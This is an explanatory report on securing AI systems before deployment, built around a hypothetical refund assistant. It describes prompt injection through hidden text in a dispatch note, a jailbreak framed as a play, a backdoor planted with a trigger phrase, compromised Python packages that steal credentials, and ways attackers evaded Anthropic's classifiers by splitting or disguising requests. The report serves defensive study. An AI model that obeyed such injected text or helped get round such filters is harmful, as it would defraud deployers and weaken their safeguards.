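# Securing AI systems before they are deployed

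## The parts of an AI system and how they can be attacked

Pre-deployment security covers the decisions and checks that an organisation makes before it exposes an AI system, or a new version of one, to real users, real data or outside systems. The organisation picks a model, decides which computers will run it, connects it to data and other software, tests the result and approves its release. Runtime controls are the filters, limits and monitors that act while the system is in use. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, similarly arranges safeguards by phase, from design and development to deployment and operation. One view is that the early decisions limit how safe a system can be, whatever anyone adds later. Judging that view requires some idea of what an AI system consists of, who supplies each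 part and where an attacker can get in.

### A refund assistant and its parts

Suppose an online retailer sets up an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Such assistants are fairly common. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, an introduction for security staff and AI developers, describes a similar agent (an AI application that carries out a series of steps for someone). This agent reads an email, summarises it and drafts a reply with a meeting time, so it needs access to email and calendar services.

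The refund assistant is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored in files. By itself, the model cannot look up an order or move money. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists the additions that turn a model into a system: retrieval software that fetches outside text, adapters that call outside services, templates that structure the model's input, and guardrails that constrain its output.

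Suppose a customer emails a retailer to say that a kettle arrived cracked. Orchestration code, the software around the model, combines the retailer's standing instructions, the passages of the refund policy that best match the complaint, and the email into one block of text. The model reads this text and outputs a structured request to look up the order. An adapter turns that request into a call to the order database, using a credential that the retailer issued for the purpose, and adds the result to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs a request for a refund, which another adapter passes to the payment service. The model then runs a final time to write the reply to the customer.

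Three kinds of organisation are involved. The developer trained the model. The platform provider supplies the platform, meaning the service and software that run the model and connect it to data and tools. The deployer, here the retailer, puts the system to use.

| Part | In the refund assistant | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The language model itself | The developer, and the deployer too if it trains the model further on its own data |
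| System instructions | Standing text on refund limits, tone and when to involve a member of staff | The deployer |
| Retrieved documents | The refund policy, order records, incoming emails and their attachments | The deployer for the policy and records; customers and other outsiders for the emails |
| Tools | Order look-up, refund, outgoing email | The deployer's own systems, joined to the model by the platform's software |
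| Credentials | Keys to the order database, the payment service and the mailbox | The deployer issues them; the platform may store them |
| Hosting | The machines and serving software that run the model | The platform, or the deployer if it runs the model itself |

One company can fill two of these roles. For example, a developer that sells access to its model over the internet also acts as the platform. Google contrasts that arrangement with packaged models, which the deployer builds into its own application or device. Remote access lets the provider update the model without changing the application, so the retailer may end up using a model it never tested. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the retailer can restore its own earlier instructions but can't restore a model that the provider has stopped serving. They cite an earlier study in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying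 prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, with no public changelog and no way for users to select the older version.

### Four routes of attack

Strangers write the emails listed in the table, and those emails end up in the same block of text as the retailer's instructions. Google traces prompt injection to this ambiguity between instructions and input data, and compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. In *indirect prompt injection*, which US evaluators call agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. For example, a dishonest marketplace seller adds a line of white text on a white background to a dispatch note, stating that refunds on this order now go to a different account. A customer with a cracked kettle forwards the note with her complaint.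 She never sees the line, but the orchestration code copies it into the model's input with everything else. If the model outputs a refund request with the seller's account number, and the refund tool accepts account numbers, the money goes to the seller. The attack enters through the retrieved material while the system is in use, and every part that the retailer approved before launch may be unchanged.

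In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the person using the system, and the aim is to get the model to do what its safeguards should refuse. For example, a customer asks the assistant to write a convincing message, in the retailer's name, that asks other shoppers for their card details. After the model refuses, he asks for the same message as a scene in a play about fraud, and gets it. This attack also enters during use, through the user's own words. Google classes jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, and the two can be hard to tell apart when an assistant takes its input by email. But the seller's hidden line exploits access that the retailer granted to the assistant, whereas the play gets round refusals that the developer trained into the model, and would work about as well on an assistant with no access to anything.

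A *backdoor* enters much earlier. It is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the retailer might train a downloaded model further on several thousand past refund decisions, and a contractor labelling those decisions might mark every email containing a certain odd phrase as "approve". The finished model would handle ordinary complaints correctly but approve any email that includes the phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to try it. An attacker could also have planted the backdoor before the retailer downloaded the model. Google warns that a pretrained model may have been maliciously trained or tampered with before anyone adapts it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2017 demonstration in which a maliciously trained model passed standard validation even though an attacker could control it with chosen inputs.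 Because a backdoor is part of the model's learned behaviour, it is a separate problem from model files that contain ordinary malicious code and run it on the machine that opens them.

The remaining route, a *compromised software dependency*, bypasses the model. The retailer's engineers might have built the assistant with Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for agents, and installed it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two versions of the official package with a credential stealer inside. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) explains how it worked. Installation left a small startup file that Python runs every time it starts, so the stealer ran even if nobody used the framework. It collected environment variables (settings in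 which programs often keep their keys) with names containing strings such as TOKEN or SECRET, read the environments of up to 300 other running processes, copied credential files for cloud services and developer tools, and sent all of this to an outside address. It also asked cloud services to issue new access tokens, though nobody has confirmed that any service did. Both versions still used Microsoft's genuine core package, so the framework behaved normally.

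On the refund assistant's server, the attacker would probably get the keys to the order database and the payment service, and could then issue refunds without sending an email. The attacker gets in when the engineers install the package, either when they first build the system or when they update it. Read (2026) reports in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* that the first bad version appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and that PyPI offered neither by 21:30. Two days later, it was still unknown how the attacker had obtained the right to publish under Microsoft's name.

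### Why ordinary software checks do not fully carry over

Much of the refund assistant is ordinary software, and the usual checks work on it. An engineer can read the system instructions, compare today's version with last week's, and confirm that the refund limit is still £100. Cesarano and Monperrus call such components symbolic artifacts, meaning that their behaviour follows from logic that somebody wrote down. The model's weights are trained artifacts. No line in the weights file concerns refunds, and inspection alone doesn't reveal what the weights will do. Google notes that there are too many weights to analyse by hand, and recommends treating a model as a program in which any change can have large and unpredictable effects downstream.

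Security engineers have a second way to check programs they can't easily read. They independently rebuild the program from its source code and compare the cryptographic hash of the result with that of the official download. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string. If the same source and build environment always produce an identical file, a mismatch exposes tampering.

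This method doesn't work for training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. This is partly due to rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^16 before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors working in parallel add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and Cesarano and Monperrus explain that such differences compound over millions of training steps. A hash can still show that the retailer received the file the developer released, but not how the developer's computers produced it. An attacker who controlled the training machines could therefore release a backdoored model with valid paperwork, and a clean retraining run wouldn't reveal the tampering, because its hash would differ even if the original model were clean.

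Testing is also difficult because the same input can give different outputs. A language model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the serving software usually picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities. Always picking the most likely fragment removes most of the variation. Some can remain because the serving software translates the model's operations into routines for particular hardware, and the choice of routine can change the results even when the weights stay the same. In conventional software, an input that causes a failure generally does so every time, so one test is enough to find it. But suppose the seller's hidden line works once in a hundred attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure, while an attacker who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least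 once.

Faults are also harder to notice. When an ordinary dependency changes in an incompatible way, the program usually stops with an error message. The refund assistant finds policy passages through an index. A separate embedding model built that index by turning each passage into numbers. If an engineer replaces the embedding model without rebuilding the index, searches return less relevant passages, and the assistant cites the wrong clause in replies that still read fluently. No package manager records that the index depends on that embedding model, so no tool warns the engineer. Cesarano and Monperrus found the same kind of undeclared dependency between instructions and the model they were written for.

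### How much software a deployer inherits

The familiar checks apply to the code around the model, but there is a great deal of that code. To measure how much, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a representative stack of 48 open-source projects. They used a language model to help list candidates for each job in an AI system, then kept only those that a primary source confirmed were used in production. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. These have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, and following every chain to its end gives 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages behind them another 309 million, or nearly four unselected lines for every line someone selected. The total is roughly 392 million lines.

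The count leaves out the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++, and anything the software needs only while running, such as graphics drivers, so it is too low. For the retailer it is also too high in one respect, because it includes tools for collecting data and training models, which a retailer that rents a hosted model would never install. The figure is best read as the size of the whole software chain behind an assistant of this kind, most of which the developer and the platform control. Shared infrastructure, such as the software that packages, deploys and monitors programs, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, and one compromised component there can affect data collection, training and live service.

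An AI system can include code that nobody chose to install. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway between applications and language models, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the breach to Trivy, a tool the project used for security scanning. It warns that projects may have pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, for example through an agent framework, so the retailer could have installed the data-stealing malware without having heard of LiteLLM. LiteLLM gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the index and published a timeline. LiteLLM also asks anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload,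 to check their systems.

PyPI also estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations simply fetched the newest version, which left users exposed. It based this on LiteLLM's normal rate of around 1,700 installations a minute, or some 258,000 over the period of exposure. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were not affected because the image's build specified exact versions. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package, and "cooldowns", which make the installer skip anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the March versions of LiteLLM and both of the November versions of Agent Framework. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that lets those through.

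Such precautions work only if somebody notices the bad version in time and the publisher keeps control of its accounts. In October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) attributes the breach to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. This time the attackers pushed malicious packages to Docker as well as PyPI, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

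## How security before deployment differs from security at runtime

Pre-deployment security covers decisions about safeguards made before an AI system, or a new version of it, goes into use. Runtime controls are mechanisms that act during use. A single safeguard can involve both, because developers can decide on it before deployment and it can act while the system is in use.

### Four cases that test the definitions

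Suppose the retailer decides before launch that its assistant may refund at most £100, and a programmer writes that limit into the refund tool. The decision is part of pre-deployment security, but the code that rejects a £300 request is a runtime control, so someone comparing the two kinds of security could easily count the limit under both. Because the limit is in the tool's code, the tool rejects any larger request, whatever the model outputs. If the limit were only in the system instructions, a hidden line in an email might lead the model to request £300, and the tool would pay it.

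To build a filter for hostile messages, a developer collects examples of them, trains a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to recognise them, chooses the score above which it will block a message, and tests the result, all before launch. The filter then acts on each message while the system is in use, so the test results are pre-deployment evidence about a runtime control. They can go out of date as attackers change their methods.

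Six months after launch, the retailer switches its assistant to a newer model. No customer has yet used this new version with the retailer's instructions and tools, so the checks before the switch are pre-deployment checks, even though the assistant is already live. If the platform provider changes the model without telling the retailer, nobody at the retailer decides whether to deploy it, and only monitoring at runtime is likely to reveal the change.

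If a laboratory lets its own engineers use a new model for months before selling access, runtime begins on the first day of internal use. No customer can reach the model yet, but the engineers are real users, their code is real data, and the model may hold working credentials. Security checks run only at public release come too late to protect that internal use. Even a test counts as exposure if the model can reach outside systems.

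### How official guidance divides the work

In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in 16 other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which divides the work into four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The design stage covers the choice of model, restrictions on the actions an AI component can trigger, and guardrails around its outputs, so the agencies expect an organisation to plan its runtime controls at the earliest stage. Security evaluation before release is part of deployment, and monitoring of inputs and behaviour is part of operation and maintenance.

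Updates are also part of the operation stage, but NCSC and CISA tell organisations to treat major updates "like new versions", because changing the data, model or prompts can change how the system behaves. The two agencies ask providers to offer preview access and versioned interfaces, which would let the retailer try a replacement model before its customers use it.

The US National Security Agency and partners in four other countries expanded the last two stages in April 2024. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run a system developed by someone else, mainly on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes those that merely use a system someone else has deployed. The agencies advise organisations to validate a system "before and during use", and much of their advice crosses the line between the two:

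- Inspect an imported model in a secure development zone before running it on the organisation's main network.
- Run a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before redeploying with a new version of the model.
- Prepare automated rollback, so that staff can quickly restore the last version known to work.

Rollback is another safeguard that requires work both before deployment and at runtime. Staff can restore an earlier version of the system during an incident only if somebody stored that version and tested the procedure beforehand.

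A voluntary Code of Practice followed in the UK. The government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, a European standards body.

The most recent of these lifecycles, in the 2026 guide by Hodgson and colleagues, has four phases, from design to operation. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a part of that guide, includes a table showing which of 15 families of controls apply in each phase. Eleven appear in all four, including access control, input validation, logging and red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker). Only one family, runtime monitoring and anomaly detection, is absent from both design and development. RAND calls the repetition intentional, because the same control requires different work in each phase. For example, to validate input, the retailer would decide at design which fields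 the refund tool accepts, and in operation would watch for requests that don't fit.

These phases depend on whose lifecycle it is. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* describes the operate phase as the one that integrates a trained model into applications and workflows. This phase comes after the developer has finished the model, but it includes the months the retailer spends building the refund assistant, before any customer has written to it. A deployer that reads "operate" as "after our launch" would start some of these controls too late. RAND also lists a developer's internal uses, such as research support and automated decision-making, under operation, consistent with the treatment of internal use above.

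### The argument that early choices set a ceiling

None of this guidance settles whether early decisions limit everything that comes later. The case that they do can be set out in four steps:

1. Every runtime control misses some attacks.
2. The harm from a missed attack depends on the model, the platform and the system's permissions.
3. The organisation fixes the model, platform and permissions before launch.
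4. Therefore, choices before launch limit how safe the system can be, whatever anyone adds later.

In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) divide the lifecycle into 32 stages according to who can attack each one and what that attacker can reach. They argue that compromises that enter while a developer is making the model, such as poisoned data in the training that teaches it to refuse, spread to every later stage and are "seldom remediable by deployment-time controls alone". They base this on an analysis of earlier literature and present their examples of real attacks as illustrations.

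The claim is also narrower than the ceiling argument, because it concerns only tampering, while the ceiling argument also covers an ordinary choice between two honestly made models. And a runtime control may reduce the harm from a flaw it can't fix. If the retailer's model has a backdoor, a £100 limit in the refund tool won't remove it, but it will still block a £300 refund.

Batzolis and colleagues found a related imbalance in the rules when they mapped 33 provisions from the EU AI Act, a US government framework and an international management standard to the stages where each applies. Of the 11 provisions on data and model development, ten govern what the developer decides. All 22 provisions on later stages call for evidence, such as documentation, logs and incident reports. A deployer could meet all its obligations even if no outsider had checked its model's most important design choices.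 The researchers acknowledge that other analysts might place some provisions differently.

#### Do all runtime controls miss attacks?

A filter estimates how likely a message is to be hostile and blocks those that score above a threshold, so a hostile message that scores just below it gets through. Hard limits, and designs that restrict which data can reach which tool, don't depend on guessing intent. For example, a refund tool with a £100 limit rejects a £300 refund however the email requesting it is worded.

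Hard limits can also miss attacks, but only those that their author failed to rule out. The programmer may forget that a second tool refunds delivery charges, or an attacker may ask for forty refunds of £90. This exception barely weakens the conclusion of the ceiling argument, since somebody usually sets the limit before launch. It does count against any version of the argument that assumes runtime controls inherently miss some attacks.

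#### What else determines the harm?

The harm from a missed attack depends on the model, platform and permissions, and when the attack is repeated, it also depends on how soon somebody notices. Suppose an instruction hidden in a seller's dispatch notes succeeds against a retailer's AI assistant once an hour and costs the retailer £100 each time. If an alert leads staff to stop the assistant after three hours, the loss is £300. If nobody notices until the accounts are reviewed after 30 days, it is £72,000. Controls for stopping an attack can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The NSA recommends having a way to block suspicious users immediately, or to disconnect all inbound connections in a major incident.

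#### Are the early choices really fixed?

Pre-deployment decisions do not literally set the limit, because the retailer can lower its refund limit at any time, cancel a credential in the middle of an attack, or replace the model. One could defend the claim by treating each change as a new version, so that the decision still comes before that version is deployed. But that makes the claim true by definition, and it no longer helps anyone decide where to spend effort.

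A more useful version of the argument is about how hard each choice is to reverse. The current model and permissions limit the harm until someone changes them. Changing a number in the refund tool may take minutes, but replacing the model means repeating the tests, which could take weeks. The retailer can't change the developer's training data at all. The argument is therefore strongest for the model and its training, and weakest for permissions that staff can withdraw quickly.

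#### What if nobody foresaw the attack?

Choices made before deployment rely on tests, and no test covers an attack that nobody has thought of. A retailer might pick a model because it resisted every attack in a test set, then find in its logs months later that a new attack works half the time. The choice of model limited how safe the system could be, but the retailer could not see that limit until the system was in use.

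Companies that sell runtime products draw a stronger conclusion. Palo Alto Networks' *Drift, Noise, and Manipulation* presents runtime security as the only way to trust AI in real conditions, and recommends the company's own product, Prisma AIRS. It argues that customers' language and market conditions change after launch, that real attacks happen in production, and that reviewing logs days later can't stop a data leak in progress. These are sound reasons to monitor a live system, and NCSC and CISA, which have no product to sell, also advise organisations to watch for gradual changes in behaviour.

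Palo Alto Networks gives no measurements, however, and it overstates its case when it claims that models start evolving as soon as they are exposed to real-world conditions. In the refund assistant, the input changes, but the weights stay the same until somebody trains or replaces the model. In one of the company's examples, a user tricks a customer service bot into refunding an order that doesn't exist. A refund tool that looked up the order before paying would stop this without having to judge the user's message.

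### A worked example of expected loss

A simple calculation helps to compare the model, the filter and the refund limit. Suppose a retailer that trades in euros receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, and that every successful attack takes the largest refund the tool allows. Then:

*expected loss = hostile messages × share the model obeys × share the filter misses × largest refund*

All the figures here are invented. If attackers send 10,000 hostile messages, the model follows 5% of them and the filter misses 10%, then 50 attacks succeed (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10). If each one obtains the largest refund, €5,000, the retailer loses €250,000. The table shows the results of varying each factor.

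| Share the model obeys | Largest refund | Loss if the filter misses 10% | Loss if the filter misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €5,000 | €250,000 | €1,500,000 |
| 0.5% | €5,000 | €25,000 | €150,000 |
| 5% | €50 | €2,500 | €15,000 |
| 0.5% | €50 | €250 | €1,500 |

The weaker filter makes every loss six times as large. But with the original model, the weaker filter and a €50 limit, the retailer loses €15,000, far less than the €250,000 it would lose with the better filter and a €5,000 limit. To cut the loss to €2,500 by improving the filter alone, it would need one that misses one hostile message in a thousand.

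Early choices get no extra weight in the formula because its four factors are multiplied together. A filter that misses a tenth as many messages reduces the loss exactly as much as a model that obeys a tenth as many. The refund limit differs because it also reduces the loss even if the model and filter both fail. If the model obeyed every message and the filter caught none, the retailer would lose €50 million with the €5,000 limit and €500,000 with the €50 limit. An attacker could exceed either figure by sending more messages, but a cap on total refunds, say €1,000 a day, would hold however many arrived.

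The formula doesn't account for customers' waiting time. Under the lower limit, every customer with a broken €400 washing machine would have to wait for a member of staff.

#### Where the multiplication misleads

Multiplying the two percentages assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's. In the first row of the table, the model would obey 500 of the 10,000 messages and the filter would miss 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, the filter would miss 50 of the 500 messages that the model obeys. But those 500 may be the cleverly disguised ones that the filter also misses. The loss could be anywhere from zero, if the filter catches all 500, to €2.5 million, ten times the estimate, if it misses them all. Testing the model and the filter separately doesn't show where in this range the loss falls, so the retailer needs to know how often the filter misses the messages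 that the model obeys.

The messages may also depend on one another, because an attacker who finds wording that works will send it again. Suppose all 10,000 messages are copies of one email, and either all of them get past both the filter and the model or none do. If the chance of success is 0.5% (5% × 10%), the expected loss is still €250,000. But the retailer now has a 99.5% chance of losing nothing and a 0.5% chance of losing €50 million, so a budget based on the average would be of little use.

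Finally, one break-in can disable several safeguards. Batzolis and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over the automated pipeline that builds and releases a system. The attacker could insert a poisoned model, alter the records so that the model appears to have passed its evaluation, turn off the guardrails and suppress the alerts. The NSA similarly warns that advanced attackers combine methods, which makes them more effective at getting through layered defences.

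### How much a filter can add to an unchanged model

The hypothetical filters missed 10% or 60% of hostile messages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published measurements of real filters, which show how much a runtime control can improve security without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter on the user's messages and another on Claude's output. The filters were meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

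#### The first generation

To build the filters, the researchers start with a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train the filters on the results, along with harmless material from other sources. The output filter scores the answer again after each new fragment of text and stops it partway if the score gets too high. To cover a new danger, the researchers can change the rules and generate new training data.

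Sharma and colleagues first built a very strict prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

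The researchers then trained a less restrictive version to block information about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that the filters reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 generated prompts. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. Sharma and colleagues note that this increase was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions.

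So a runtime control reduced jailbreak success almost twentyfold without any change to the weights. Such a control can also do more than the developer's safety training. Sharma and colleagues tested several configurations on a sample of prompts from the prize competition. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, Claude with its normal refusal training to about 14%, and Claude with both prototype filters to 0.5%. Participants had often softened their questions to get past the filters, which probably explains why even the model without refusal training scored so low. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the ceiling argument, in which the choice of model largely determines how well a system resists attack.

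The filters failed under further pressure. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system they guarded, using eight questions on chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question together spent around 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that participants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have. It adds that it left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have updated them.

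A fault elsewhere in the system can also make a good filter ineffective. During the earlier competition, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more fragments of text after the filter had correctly flagged an answer.

The same miss rate can lead to very different levels of harm, depending on how many times an attacker must succeed. Someone stealing from the refund assistant needs to succeed only once, but making a weapon takes many steps. In a simple model that Sharma and colleagues call illustrative, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project takes ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten about 0.6% of the time, though partial answers would help too.

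#### The 2026 successor

Attackers who adapt to a published filter have defeated many of them, and Anthropic's researchers found weaknesses in their own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that some attackers broke a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, while others got the model to answer in a disguised form that the output filter couldn't interpret without seeing the question. The researchers responded with three changes:

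- An *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the question. It made disguises harder to use, but cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of filters.
- A *two-stage cascade* sends all traffic through a cheap filter and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The cheap filter can afford many false alarms, since it doesn't refuse anything itself.
- A *linear probe* replaces the cheap filter. While the model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations, and the probe computes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model has already done most of the work, so the probe costs almost nothing.

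In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

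| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found / attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computing for one of the company's larger models, down from 23.7% with the original classifiers.

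Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%, the drop is only about a third. The two-stage cascade had an even lower refusal rate.

The evidence on security is promising but limited. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system after 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. At the rate found for the first-generation system, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the final system were no more secure than the first. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the prize rules and questions changed between rounds.

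No participant found a universal jailbreak that obtained all eight answers from the final system with at least half the detail. No participant in the prize programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who the testers are and what resources they have.

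A second filter adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different filters ranked the same set of jailbreak attempts. Two separate classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the probe agreed with the stronger classifier, even though all three had learned from similar examples. Combining the stronger classifier with the probe also reduced successful attacks more than combining the two classifiers.

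Disguising an attack can also weaken it. On a set of difficult science questions, two methods of splitting and disguising text reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. An attack that gets past the filter may therefore get a worse answer, which makes the combined defence stronger than simple multiplication suggests. The researchers worried about the gap between the two methods because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. A request to send a refund is also far simpler than a hard science question, so the model could probably still follow it under heavier disguise.

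A retailer that rents a hosted model couldn't ordinarily build such a probe itself, because the probe needs activations from inside the model, which a text interface doesn't provide. The retailer would also need a new probe whenever the model changed. The early choice of model and platform therefore affects which runtime controls are available later. The separate classifiers would be easier to copy, but Anthropic's detect a subject that few customers ever raise, while a fraudulent refund request is about the same things as an honest one. Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype only on a chatbot with preset questions, so it is unclear how well such filters would work in other settings.

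## Checking where a model came from and whether its files are intact

To build a probe like Anthropic's, a retailer would have to run the model itself, and for that it needs the model's files. Open-weight models usually come from a hub, a website where anyone can publish a model and anyone else can download it. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million. Suppose the retailer finds a model there for its refund assistant. Before loading it, the engineers need to answer three questions:

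- Who made the model?
- Are these the files that its maker published?
- Is it safe to load them?

Whether a model's publisher is trustworthy, whether its files are unaltered, and whether they are safe to load are separate questions, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others. A respected laboratory could publish a file that runs hidden commands if somebody had broken into its systems, and a criminal's file can arrive exactly as the criminal made it. Even good answers to all three don't show how the model will behave, because training can plant behaviour that no file check reveals.

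A retailer that rents a hosted model never receives the files, so it relies on the platform to make these checks.

### How loading a model can run code

Loading a model means reading its files and rebuilding the model in memory. Many Python programs save and load objects with pickle, a module that comes with the language. A pickle file is a series of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python runs to rebuild the saved object (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*). Some instructions create simple values, while others import a Python function by name and call it with arguments from the file.

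Some instructions in a pickle file call functions for legitimate reasons, such as reading an object's weights from a second file. But the interpreter doesn't restrict which functions a file can name. If a file names the function that passes commands to the operating system, the command runs on the retailer's server as soon as an engineer loads the model. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model, so nothing looks wrong. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

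Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file stores the weight values and has no place for instructions to call functions. Independent auditors have reviewed the format, and Kellas and colleagues report that it is considered secure.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (folders of model files with a version history), each with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle model, and 21% offered no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. These shares may have changed since. Many publishers who add a safetensors version keep the pickle file for older programs, so a program may still load the riskier file.

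PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has a "weights-only" mode that reads pickle files but allows only a short list of approved functions. This mode has been the default since late 2024. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, and found that 15.4% had at least one model this mode would block. Many of the blocked functions came from ordinary libraries. The makers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the protection off so that their own models would load.

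PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, analyses each library's code to produce a separate list of permitted functions for that library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in a test set, some of which were synthetic, and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. It did better than the alternatives they tested, but an engineer with a deadline might well turn off a tool that fails to load about one harmless model in five. An attacker could also try to do harm with the permitted functions.

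### What safetensors doesn't cover

A model's weights can't be used without a description of its structure, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. A configuration file usually supplies the settings, and a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers supplies the code. If the library doesn't include the structure, the publisher can put Python code in the repository next to the weights. Transformers runs that code if the engineer loading the model sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The code can then do anything the engineer's account is allowed to do, even if the weights are in a safe file.

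Configuration files carry a similar risk. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites earlier work on malicious configurations that trigger code during loading, even when nobody has altered the model file.

Some other formats describe a whole model as data. Keras, another popular library, saves a model as an archive containing a text file that lists its layers. One kind of layer can hold compiled Python code, so Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, that refuses to load such code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines several loading mechanisms that their makers promote as secure. It reports six previously unknown flaws, some of them in Keras's safe mode, that each let a model file run an attacker's code. The paper's survey of practitioners also found that names like "safe mode" lead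 people to trust these settings more than they should.

Safety therefore depends on the program that reads the file as well as on the format, and the retailer needs to keep that program up to date. This is also a good reason to follow the NSA's advice and open an imported model in a separate development zone first. If the model runs malicious code there, the code won't have access to the keys to the payment service.

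### What file scanners find and miss

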